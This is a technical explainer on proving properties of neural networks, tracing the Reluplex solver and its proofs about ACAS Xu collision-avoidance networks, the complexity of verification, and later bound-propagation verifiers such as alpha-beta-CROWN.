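# Verifying deployed neural networks: scaling the Reluplex approach and working with AI developers

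## What it means to verify a neural network, and how the Reluplex project began

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that aims to prove, by computation, that a neural network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. If the condition fails, the computation should produce an input that violates it. Verification matters most for safety-critical systems, such as flight control and automated driving, whose failure can injure or kill people. In 2017 five researchers at Stanford University published Reluplex, the first program to prove such conditions for a neural network built for a real task, in this case a prototype system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Intel paid for part of the work, and members of its research laboratory joined the effort to verify larger networks and find developers who would supply them. Nearly ten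 years later, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the field's annual contest between tools, still describes the problem as open.

### Layers, weights and ReLUs

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. In a feed-forward network, the kind Reluplex handles, the numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction, and each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies every number arriving from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the step from one layer to the next as

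Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

where Vᵢ is the column of values in layer i, Wᵢ the matrix of weights leading into that layer and Bᵢ its biases. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, x). It leaves a positive number alone (the unit is then active) and replaces a negative one with zero (inactive).

During training, a program adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs come close to a set of examples. After that they stay fixed, and a patient person could calculate the output for a given input by hand. Working out what the network does for *all* inputs is much harder, because each ReLU follows one of two rules depending on the input, and the number of possible combinations can double with each added ReLU.

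### A query, worked through on a heating controller

Suppose a small network controls the heating in a house. Its one input, x, is the room temperature in degrees Celsius, and its one output, y, is the heating power in kilowatts. Between them sits a hidden layer of four ReLUs:

h₁ = max(0, 20 − x), h₂ = max(0, x − 30.2), h₃ = max(0, x − 30.3), h₄ = max(0, x − 30.4)

y = h₁ + 10h₂ − 20h₃ + 10h₄

The first unit is the useful one, adding a kilowatt for each degree below 20. The other three represent the odd leftover units that training can produce. The engineers want the heating off in a warm room, so they write a *property*: for every x from 25 to 35, y must be at most 0. A property consists of a set of allowed inputs and a requirement on the outputs.

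An engineer who tests every half degree from 25 to 35 runs 21 tests, and the network passes them all with y exactly 0. But at 30.3 degrees, h₂ is 0.1 and the other three units are 0, so y is 1 and the heating runs at a kilowatt in a room that is already hot. The fault occurs between 30.2 and 30.4 degrees, and the engineer tested no temperature in that range.

A verifier looks for the fault directly. In the notation of *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the network is a function f, the allowed inputs form a set X, and ψ is the requirement on the output. The goal is to prove

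for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds,

and the usual way to do it is to search for the opposite, some x in X for which ψ(f(x)) fails. Such an x is a *counterexample*. One network together with one property, put to a verifier as a search of this kind, makes a *query*. For the heating controller the query asks for an x between 25 and 35 with y above 0. The correct answer is SAT, short for satisfiable, and 30.3 will do as the counterexample. If the engineers retrain the network and the last three units disappear, no such x exists. The answer becomes UNSAT, unsatisfiable, and the property holds for every temperature in the range, including those nobody would have thought to try.

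An UNSAT result means the property holds, which tends to confuse newcomers, but current practice still follows this convention. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of the common query language, in which a user declares a network's inputs and outputs and then lists assertions about them. The competition's organisers treat those assertions as the description of a counterexample, so a tool proves the property by showing that nothing satisfies them all. They also set a time limit for each query, since a verifier may run out of time before it reaches an answer.

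A verifier is *sound* if it never returns UNSAT when a counterexample exists, and *complete* if it settles every query, given enough time. The heating controller shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. A weaker property, that the power never exceeds 2 kilowatts between 25 and 35 degrees, is true because the power peaks at 1 kilowatt. A quick method might work out limits for each hidden unit separately, finding that h₂ is at most 4.8, h₄ is at most 4.6, and h₃ is at least 0. These limits imply only that y is at most 94, which is correct but too loose to prove the property, so the method has to return "unknown". The three units cannot take those values together because they all depend on the same x. A complete verifier accounts for that dependence, which takes more computing time.

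Soundness matters more than completeness, and the competition's scoring reflects this. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and none for a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Katz and colleagues prove that the rules of Reluplex are sound and complete, but they note that their program, which uses rounded arithmetic for speed, does not fully guarantee soundness.

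Many networks take inputs that are harder to describe than a temperature. Hardly anyone can write "contains a pedestrian" as a condition on the pixels of a photograph, for example, so researchers have mostly turned to *local robustness*, which needs no such description. A network is locally robust at a given input if no change to that input below a stated size alters the network's decision. Local robustness is the most widely studied property in the field, but it covers only inputs close to the chosen one.

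Calling a network "verified" is meaningless without naming the property that was verified. Lindsey Kuper (2017) complained in *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to*, an Intel Labs blog post, that people leave this out when they speak of verifying a system. Kuper compared the question "is this network safe to use?" with "is this software secure?", to which a security engineer would respond by asking which attacks the owner has in mind. Somebody has to decide which properties would amount to safety before there is anything to prove.

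### What 1.5 million simulated encounters could not settle

The aircraft system that Reluplex analysed shows why people would want a proof even when they already have many tests. The system was ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had computed a table that scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The scores depend on seven quantities that describe an encounter, including the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), both speeds and the previous advisory. Even after heavy thinning, the table had 120 million grid points and took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce the scores in 2.4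 megabytes. To make it faster, they then replaced the single network with 45 small ones, which Reluplex analysed.

Julian and colleagues tested the single large network in 1.5 million simulated encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.272 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ for the table. They later tested the 45 networks in 10 million encounters, and the final version again did slightly better than an updated table, at 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ compared with 1.472 × 10⁻⁴. By this measure, the networks were at least as safe as the tables they replaced. But the same researchers wrote that "simulations are not enough to guarantee" correct behaviour in every state, and Katz and colleagues made the same objection to the test with 1.5 million encounters.

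The objection is that simulation only estimates how often something goes wrong across a typical mix of encounters. A small pocket of bad advisories, the equivalent of the 0.2-degree gap in the heating controller, may barely change that estimate or may never come up. An engineer could check every entry in a table, but a network is a continuous function that also has an output for every point between the entries. Even at the entries, the network doesn't always match the table. When Julian and colleagues compared the two across the whole grid, the large network's preferred advisory differed at 2.02% of the points, or about 2.4 million of them. Many of these differences are probably harmless, since the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores, but the percentage doesn't show which ones.

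Running more simulations has limits when failures are rare. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at Stanford and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, notes that if the chance of a near collision is one in a billion, a reliable estimate takes billions of simulated encounters. Engineers can direct the simulations towards failures, and one technique, adaptive stress testing, uses machine learning to search for the most likely ones. These methods are good at finding faults, but they do not cover every scenario, so finding none does not guarantee that none exist. Formal proof, by contrast, can give a guarantee under stated assumptions.

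One property that Katz and colleagues proved is, roughly, that the network's output is "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. The proof covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in the region they specified, with, in their words, "no irregularities hiding between the discrete points". It leaves out much that the simulations included, such as noisy sensors and two aircraft moving over time, and it gives no collision rate. An engineer deciding whether to trust the system would want both the proof and the simulations.

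### Intel, Stanford and the appeal for networks

Before Reluplex, no tool could produce proofs of this kind for a network of practical use. Katz and colleagues reported that earlier dedicated tools could handle at most a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Each of the 45 aircraft networks has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. The Stanford team consisted of Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer. Julian and Kochenderfer had also built the aircraft networks, so the team already included the developers of its test case. This made the start unusually easy, and a team that wants to verify an outside company's network cannot count on the same advantage.

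Intel became involved while the work was under way. In her post of 30 May 2017, Kuper wrote that a group at Intel Labs, including Tatiana Shpeisman and Justin Gottschlich, had begun sponsoring the Stanford researchers and collaborating with them a few months earlier. The Reluplex paper appeared that July at CAV, the main conference on computer-aided verification, and its acknowledgements list a grant from Intel. In 2024 CAV gave its annual award to the five authors for applying verification techniques to real-world deep networks.

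Kuper's post was the first of two, and the second ended with the team's plans for the solver. The next version was to handle activation functions other than ReLU and the convolutional networks common in image processing, and the team wanted to make it faster. They also wanted to try it on more networks, especially ones from safety-critical systems. Kuper asked readers to get in touch if they had a network that the solver, or its next version, might be able to handle.

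The following year, the two groups set out a research programme in a three-page progress report, *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018). They wanted to verify networks of thousands of units or more, and proposed two ways to work towards this. The first was to build better verifiers. Reluplex is an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Earlier researchers had mostly used general-purpose solvers on neural networks. Kuper and colleagues argued for solvers designed around the specific problem, as Reluplex is designed around ReLUs, and they were already extending Reluplex to approximations of other activation functions.

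The other direction was to design networks that are easier to verify. A developer might accept a smaller and perhaps less accurate network, use only ReLUs and similar functions, store the weights at lower precision, or remove connections that contribute little. In the team's first experiments, networks with many narrow layers were generally easier for the solver than networks with a few wide ones. Splitting one network into a family of small ones also helped. The aircraft networks were already split this way, though their designers had done it for speed on limited hardware.

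The report supports these suggestions with observations and references rather than measurements, and at least one of them reduced accuracy on the team's own test case. When Julian and colleagues removed connections from the large aircraft network, its errors had doubled by the 60% mark, while earlier work on image networks had removed 90% without loss of accuracy. Design changes also have to come early, because a verification team that first sees a network after training can do little about its layers or activation functions unless the developer is willing to retrain it.

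Anyone who takes up the 2017 appeal today, from either side, has three practical questions to answer. The first is whether current verifiers can settle queries on the developer's actual network, or on a smaller one the developer would accept in its place. The second is whether the two sides can cooperate, because the verification team needs the weights and the help of engineers who can say which inputs occur and which outputs would be dangerous. The third is how much a proof should count for the person deciding whether to deploy. The first case study offers little precedent for this, because the version of ACAS X that regulators accepted for airliners uses a lookup table. Katz, Moss and colleagues expect that certifying systems with neural networks will take new regulatory processes.

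## How Reluplex settles a query

Most of a query is linear. Every weighted sum in the network is a linear equation, and limits such as "x lies between 0 and 1" are linear inequalities. The *simplex method*, a standard algorithm from linear programming, either finds values that satisfy all such conditions or shows that none exist. It cannot handle ReLUs, which switch between two linear rules. Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", extends the method to cover them.

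### Simplex with ReLUs that may disagree

The simplex method keeps a current value, a lower limit and an upper limit for every variable. The values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their limits, and the method brings these back one at a time. Each equation has a single variable on its left-hand side, whose value follows from the variables on the right. An *update* changes a right-hand variable and recomputes every left-hand variable that depends on it. The method cannot change a left-hand variable directly, so when one is out of range, it first performs a *pivot*, which rearranges the equation to swap that variable with one on the right. Once every value is within its limits, the answer is SAT. If a left-hand variable is out of range and no variable on the right can move in the direction that would help without passing its own limit, the answer is UNSAT.

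The obvious way to add ReLUs is to try both cases for each, active and inactive, since any combination of cases leaves a purely linear problem. The number of combinations doubles with each ReLU, so one aircraft network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues report that solvers using this method do slow down exponentially, and that it works only for very small networks.

Reluplex postpones deciding whether each ReLU is active or inactive. It represents each ReLU by two variables. The backward-facing variable, b, is the weighted sum from the previous layer, and the forward-facing variable, f, is the value passed to the next. In a correct solution f equals max(0, b), but the two may disagree during the search, just as variables in the simplex method may temporarily be outside their limits. Reluplex first brings all variables within their limits. Then it picks a pair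 that disagrees and updates one variable to match the other, pivoting first if both are on the left-hand sides of equations. If this pushes another variable outside its limits, Reluplex fixes that next.

### An example with two units

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, y = f₁ + f₂

The paper describes the example network's output y as always identical to its input x. The equations as printed compute the absolute value |x|, which equals x on the range the example uses. The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 produces a y between 0.5 and 1.

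To put the equations into simplex form, Reluplex adds three variables, each measuring how far one equation is from holding: a₁ = b₁ − x, a₂ = b₂ + x and a₃ = y − f₁ − f₂. Each has a lower and an upper limit of 0. Every variable starts at 0, and the search runs as follows.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
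| Update y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ is 0.5 |
| Pivot a₃ with f₁, return a₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ differs from max(0, b₁) |
| Update b₁ to match f₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ is 0.5 |
| Pivot a₁ with x, return a₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₂ is 0.5 |
| Pivot a₂ with b₂, return a₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

Reluplex cannot change a₃ while it is on the left of its equation, so the first pivot rewrites the equation as f₁ = y − f₂ − a₃. Reluplex then returns a₃ to 0, which raises f₁ to 0.5. Every variable is now within its limits, so an ordinary simplex solver would stop here. Its answer would be wrong, because f₁ is 0.5 while max(0, b₁) is still 0. Reluplex continues until every pair also satisfies fᵢ = max(0, bᵢ). It finds a solution at x = 0.5 and y = 0.5 without having to try the active and inactive cases separately.

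### Splitting, and how to do less of it

Repairs cannot settle every query. If x in the same network is limited to between −0.4 and 0.4, and the query again requires a y of at least 0.5, no x satisfies it, because |x| is at most 0.4. Reluplex could keep repairing pairs without ever finding a solution. The limits on the separate variables don't rule out a solution either, because f₁ and f₂ can each reach 0.4, which would allow a y of 0.8.

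Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair, and when a pair's count reaches 5, it *splits* that ReLU into an active case (b at least 0) and an inactive case (b at most 0). Katz and colleagues chose 5 by experiment. In this query, the active case for the first unit requires x to be at least 0. Then b₂ is at most 0, so f₂ is 0 and y cannot exceed 0.4. In the inactive case, f₁ is 0, and y again cannot exceed 0.4. Neither case can satisfy the query, and together they cover every possible x, so the answer is UNSAT.

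A single split settled both ReLUs, because the new limit on b₁ also determined the sign of b₂. Reluplex does this by *bound tightening*, which uses the equations to derive narrower limits for one variable from the limits on others. If b can only be positive, the unit must be active, and if b can only be negative, it must be inactive. Either way, the ReLU becomes linear and needs no split. Simplex programs usually tighten bounds sparingly because it takes time, but it was worth the time on the aircraft networks, where Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to settle the rest.

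Tightening can also reveal a contradiction, when the lower limit on some variable rises above its upper limit. Reluplex then uses a form of *conflict analysis*, a standard technique in logic solvers, to work out which split was responsible, and it undoes all the later splits at once. For example, suppose the search is eight splits deep and the contradiction follows from limits that split 5 introduced. Reluplex undoes splits 6, 7 and 8 together, while a simple solver would try the other case of each one and reach the same contradiction every time.

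In exact arithmetic, none of these steps can lose a solution. A pivot only rewrites an equation, a tightened limit follows from existing limits, and the two cases of a split cover every possibility. The search also always ends. There are finitely many ReLUs to split, and once all of them are split, the simplex method, with a suitable rule for choosing pivots, settles the linear problem that remains.

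Katz and colleagues describe another shortcut that gives up part of this guarantee. If b's lower limit is only very slightly below 0, the solver may raise it to 0 and treat the unit as active. Any solution it then finds is valid for the original query. If it finds none, it cannot yet answer UNSAT, because a solution may lie in the range it excluded.

### Why the worst case is hard

Even with these savings, each split can double the remaining work. There is reason to doubt that any algorithm avoids such growth on every network, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is an *NP-complete* problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody has found a fast algorithm for any of them, though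 one such algorithm would yield fast algorithms for all.

The usual way to prove that a problem is this hard is to rewrite a problem already known to be hard as a special case of it. Katz and colleagues started from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause hold. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give an example with four variables:

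(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and make each variable an input to a network. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and a clause with the entries p, q and r becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r)

A clause's value is 0 if all three of its entries are 0 and exactly 1 if at least one is 1, because the ReLU prevents extra true entries from raising the total. The network's output is the sum of the three clause values, and the query is whether that output can be 3. With X₁ and X₂ true and the other two variables false, the output is 3, so the formula is satisfiable. With all four false, the first clause fails and the output is 2. A verifier that answers the query therefore also determines whether the formula is satisfiable, and the construction works for formulas of any length.

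It has one loophole, which is that a network also accepts fractions. If every input is 0.5, the entries of each clause add up to 1.5 and the clause comes to 1, even in a formula that no choice of true and false can satisfy. Katz and colleagues added units to keep each input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that these units, as printed, rule out nothing between 0 and 1. Their replacement computes

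max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The query then requires this value to be 0 for every input.

Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the other half of the proof, which has to show that the problem is in NP. The 2017 argument relied on checking a counterexample by running the network on it, but it put no limit on how many digits the counterexample might need, so writing it down could in principle take too long. Sälzer and Lange instead check a list of which ReLUs are active, which leaves a linear problem that a computer can solve quickly. The theorem therefore stands. The new proof also traces the difficulty to the ReLUs, because a fast algorithm exists if their number stays below a fixed limit, however many weights the network has.

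Sälzer and Lange prove that the result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three different values. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verifying networks with one hidden layer is also hard when the property only sets an upper limit on a single output, like the property for the heating controller.

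### What changed in October 2026

Theorists relied on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* to determine how slow the worst case has to be, because NP-completeness alone does not settle this. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 the hypothesis that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. It had consequences for networks because Sälzer and Lange's construction turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a single hidden layer of just 2n + m ReLUs.

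A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one, so a brute-force method can check the regions one by one. With d inputs, k hidden layers and at most n units in each layer, there are at most on the order of n to the power k × d regions. For one of the aircraft networks, with 5 inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, this bound is roughly 10⁵¹. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) showed that, if the hypothesis holds, no algorithm can do essentially better than brute force in the worst case.

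The hypothesis turned out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential, with a machine-checked proof. An internal Claude model found another, which appears in Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The argument that brute force is optimal relied on the hypothesis, so it no longer holds, though its conclusion may still be true. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the failure of the hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false.

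The NP-completeness of verification never depended on the hypothesis. Other results by Froese and colleagues suggest that keeping the number of inputs small is not enough to make verification fast in general. These results rest on a different assumption, which the refutation does not affect. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, was still open when Fortnow discussed it on 3 December in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

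The new algorithms are unlikely to make verifiers faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory. The theoretical gain also does not automatically extend to other NP-complete problems, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithms will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method practical SAT solvers use. Reluplex uses the same kind of conflict analysis.

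### The aircraft networks

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable on the networks people build. Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which compress the 2-gigabyte table to less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. It takes the remaining five quantities as inputs and gives each advisory a score, and the advisory with the lowest score is the best.

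Katz and colleagues describe these networks as early prototypes, as do Bak and Tran (2022) in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, who also call them a proposal. Neither paper reports that a neural version entered service or establishes whether one did later. The study is therefore not evidence that such networks guide aircraft today.

The team first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, using two of the networks and a four-hour limit. Each query asked whether some input could bring a chosen output up to a given value, and the answer was always SAT. Reluplex settled all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds each. Gurobi, an optimisation program, settled three in a second each and timed out on the other five. Among the SMT solvers, Yices and MathSat settled two each, while CVC4 and Z3 settled none. According to its logs, Gurobi was quick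 whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out whenever it could not.

This supports the decision to build a dedicated solver, but the test was narrow. Every query had a solution, so the test did not measure how fast the tools could prove a property. The Gurobi encoding also used a very large constant as the limit for each ReLU, and limits fitted to the individual units would probably have helped Gurobi.

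The main experiment covered ten properties. The table gives the total time for the queries that Reluplex settled, and the greatest number of nested splits, averaged over the networks.

| Property, in outline | Networks | Result | Hours | Split depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | holds for 41, timeout for 4 | 110 | 47 |
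| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 | 55 where it holds, 44 where it fails |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds | 7.8 | 22 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds | 3.5 | 21 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5.4 | 46 |
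| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 50 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | fails | 11 | 69 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | holds | 28 | 48 |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 5.5 | 49 |

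Each query pairs one network with one property. Reluplex settled 166 of 171 queries in about ten days of computing, proving the property in 130 and finding a counterexample in 36. The team judged the violations of property 2 acceptable and planned to retrain the network that failed property 8.

Reluplex avoided most of the possible cases. For property 1, the average split depth of 47 would allow more than 10¹⁴ cases per network, but Reluplex made only about 37,000 splits in each. Even the greatest depth, 69, is far below the 300 ReLUs a naive solver would have to split.

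Much of the difference in time probably comes from the size of the allowed input region. Properties 3 and 4 place the intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.5 degrees of straight ahead. Property 3 took an average of 11 minutes per network, and Property 4 took 5. Property 7, which timed out, allows the full range of all five inputs.

Some of the regions are much narrower than their descriptions suggest. In property 5, "near and approaching from the left" means that the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, at a bearing of about 11 to 23 degrees, and flying within 0.3 degrees of the directly opposite heading. The proof does not cover an intruder whose heading is one degree off. Anyone who relies on a result like this needs to read the formal definition, because the one-line summary describes many more situations than Reluplex verified.

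Katz and colleagues also tested the local robustness of one of the networks at five arbitrarily chosen input points. For five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1, they let each of the network's five inputs vary by up to δ and checked whether the best-scoring advisory could change. At three of the points, it could not change for any δ tested. At the other two, Reluplex proved that it could not change for δ = 0.025, but it could for δ = 0.05.

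The proofs became much slower as δ grew. At one of the stable points, Reluplex took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1, more than 2,000 times as long. Proving robustness for all inputs at once is harder. It requires two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the altered input, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the search is no longer confined to a small region. The team completed such proofs only for small networks.

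## How later verifiers check larger networks

The leading verifiers of 2026 still split ReLUs into active and inactive cases, as Reluplex did, but they usually calculate limits on the network's output for each case rather than solving it exactly. These limits are less precise than an exact solution but take much less computation, and graphics processors (GPUs) can calculate them for thousands of cases at once.

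### Marabou, the direct successor

Katz and a larger group presented Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, at CAV in 2019. Like Reluplex, Marabou treats a query as a set of linear conditions plus ReLUs. One of its additions, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), is a parallel divide-and-conquer strategy, which splits a hard query into smaller ones and works on them at the same time.

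Marabou 2.0, from 2024, searches for solutions by adding up the disagreement over all the ReLUs and trying to reduce the total to zero. This replaces repairing one disagreeing pair of variables at a time, as Sergei Vorobyov and Eugene Ilyushin explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Researchers still use Marabou to test new ideas, but nobody entered it in the 2026 competition, where the best tools relied on bound propagation.

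### Limits from intervals and from straight lines

*Bound propagation* computes lower and upper limits on every unit's value, layer by layer. The simplest version uses intervals. To find the highest value a weighted sum can reach, the verifier takes the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. It swaps these limits to find the lowest value. A ReLU then turns any negative limit into zero.

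The network from the Reluplex example computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x ranges from −1 to 1, each ReLU receives a number between −1 and 1 and returns one between 0 and 1, so the interval calculation gives y ≤ 2, although the true maximum is 1. As with the heating controller's limit of 94 kilowatts, the interval calculation doesn't account for the units sharing an input. In a deep network, the overestimate usually grows with every layer.

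CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of the dependence on x by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. Only an *unstable* ReLU, one that can be active for some allowed inputs and inactive for others, needs this. If its input z ranges from l, below zero, to u, above zero, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the values of the ReLU at the two ends of the range. With l = −1 and u = 1 it is (z + 1)/2, so for the example network

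y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels, and the limit is exact. The engineers could use the lines to prove that y never exceeds 1.5, whereas a verifier using intervals would return "unknown". In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and substitutes lines for ReLUs one layer at a time until it reaches a single linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over the allowed ranges is easy to calculate.

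### Choosing the slopes

Straight lines can lose information too. Suppose a network contains two identical units that cancel, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x again between −1 and 1. The output is always 0. To get an upper limit on it, a verifier needs the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx = ½ + (½ − α)x

If α is 0 or 1, the limit is 1, which is no better than intervals give. If α is ½, the x disappears and the limit falls to 0.5. The method α-CROWN repeatedly adjusts every α slightly in the direction that tightens the final limit, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so a verifier that stops adjusting early may fail to prove the property but will not prove anything false.

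No slope α brings the limit below 0.5 here, because at x = 0 the upper line has the value 0.5 and every lower line has the value 0. The gap comes from enclosing the two units separately.

Tighter enclosures exist, but they take more computation. Rosen (2026), in *(DNN)²*, adds conditions to semidefinite programs, a class of optimisation problem that can also restrict the products of different units' values. The resulting limits were consistently tighter than those of the standard semidefinite method and often matched the exact answer. At practical sizes, however, these programs are too large for the usual solvers, so much of the paper is about finding another way to solve them and confirm that the solution is optimal. The competition's winners have kept using straight lines and closed the remaining gap by splitting.

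### Branch and bound

Splitting the cancelling network at x = 0 proves that its output y is always 0. When x is at least 0, both units are active, so y = x − x = 0. When x is at most 0, both units are inactive, so y is again 0.

*Branch and bound* applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier computes limits for the whole query, and if they are too loose, it splits an unstable ReLU and computes new limits for the active and inactive cases. It drops any case whose limits rule out a counterexample and splits the others again. The search ends with SAT if the verifier finds a counterexample and with UNSAT if no cases are left. According to *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), verifiers tighten the limits after each split and use rules of thumb to keep the number of cases down.

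The heating controller needs both lines and a split to prove that its power never exceeds 2 kilowatts between 25 and 35 degrees. With the best slope, straight lines reduce the limit from 94 to 49.8, which is still useless. The verifier then splits the unit h₃, which switches on at 30.3 degrees. Below that temperature h₃ and h₄ are 0 and h₂ is at most 0.1, so the power is at most 1. Above it, h₂ and h₃ are both active and only h₄ is unstable. Its upper line gives

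y ≤ 1 − 0.21(x − 30.3)

which is also at most 1. A single split has proved the property, although three units were unstable at the start.

In this example the split simply shortens the range of x. A split deep inside a large network restricts a weighted sum of hidden units instead, and the verifier has to bring that condition into its calculation some other way. Suppose the condition is x ≥ 0, and the lines for this case give y ≤ −x. If the verifier ignores the condition and lets x range from −1 to 1, the limit is 1, reached at x = −1, an input that the split excludes. The method β-CROWN adds a multiple of the condition to the bound:

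y ≤ −x + βx, with β at least 0

This is valid because βx is never negative where the split applies. Setting β to 1 gives y ≤ 0, the best possible limit for this case. The verifier adjusts the multipliers β together with the slopes α, so it does not have to solve a separate linear program for every case.

Another refinement is the *cutting plane*, an extra inequality that holds for every real input but excludes some of the impossible combinations that the lines allow. In the cancelling network, the first unit's output never exceeds the second's, because the two are equal. Adding that inequality lowers the limit from 0.5 to 0 without any split. Such relations can't be found by hand in a large network, so an extension called BICCOS derives them from the search. When branch and bound shows that a particular combination of active and inactive units cannot occur, BICCOS turns this into an inequality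 that tightens the limits for the original query, so the search needs fewer levels of splits.

### α,β-CROWN

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all of these methods. It starts with optimised slopes, then uses branch and bound if the limits are too loose. For smaller networks it can also use mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method that represents the state of each ReLU as a 0 or a 1. A team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign maintains the verifier, which won the competition every year from 2021 to 2024 and again in 2026.

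Much of α,β-CROWN's speed comes from bounding many cases at once on a GPU, whereas Reluplex worked through its cases one after another. This is possible because each case needs the same series of matrix multiplications, only with different slopes and multipliers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that auto_LiRPA, the library α,β-CROWN is built on, can bound up to hundreds of thousands of open cases in one pass.

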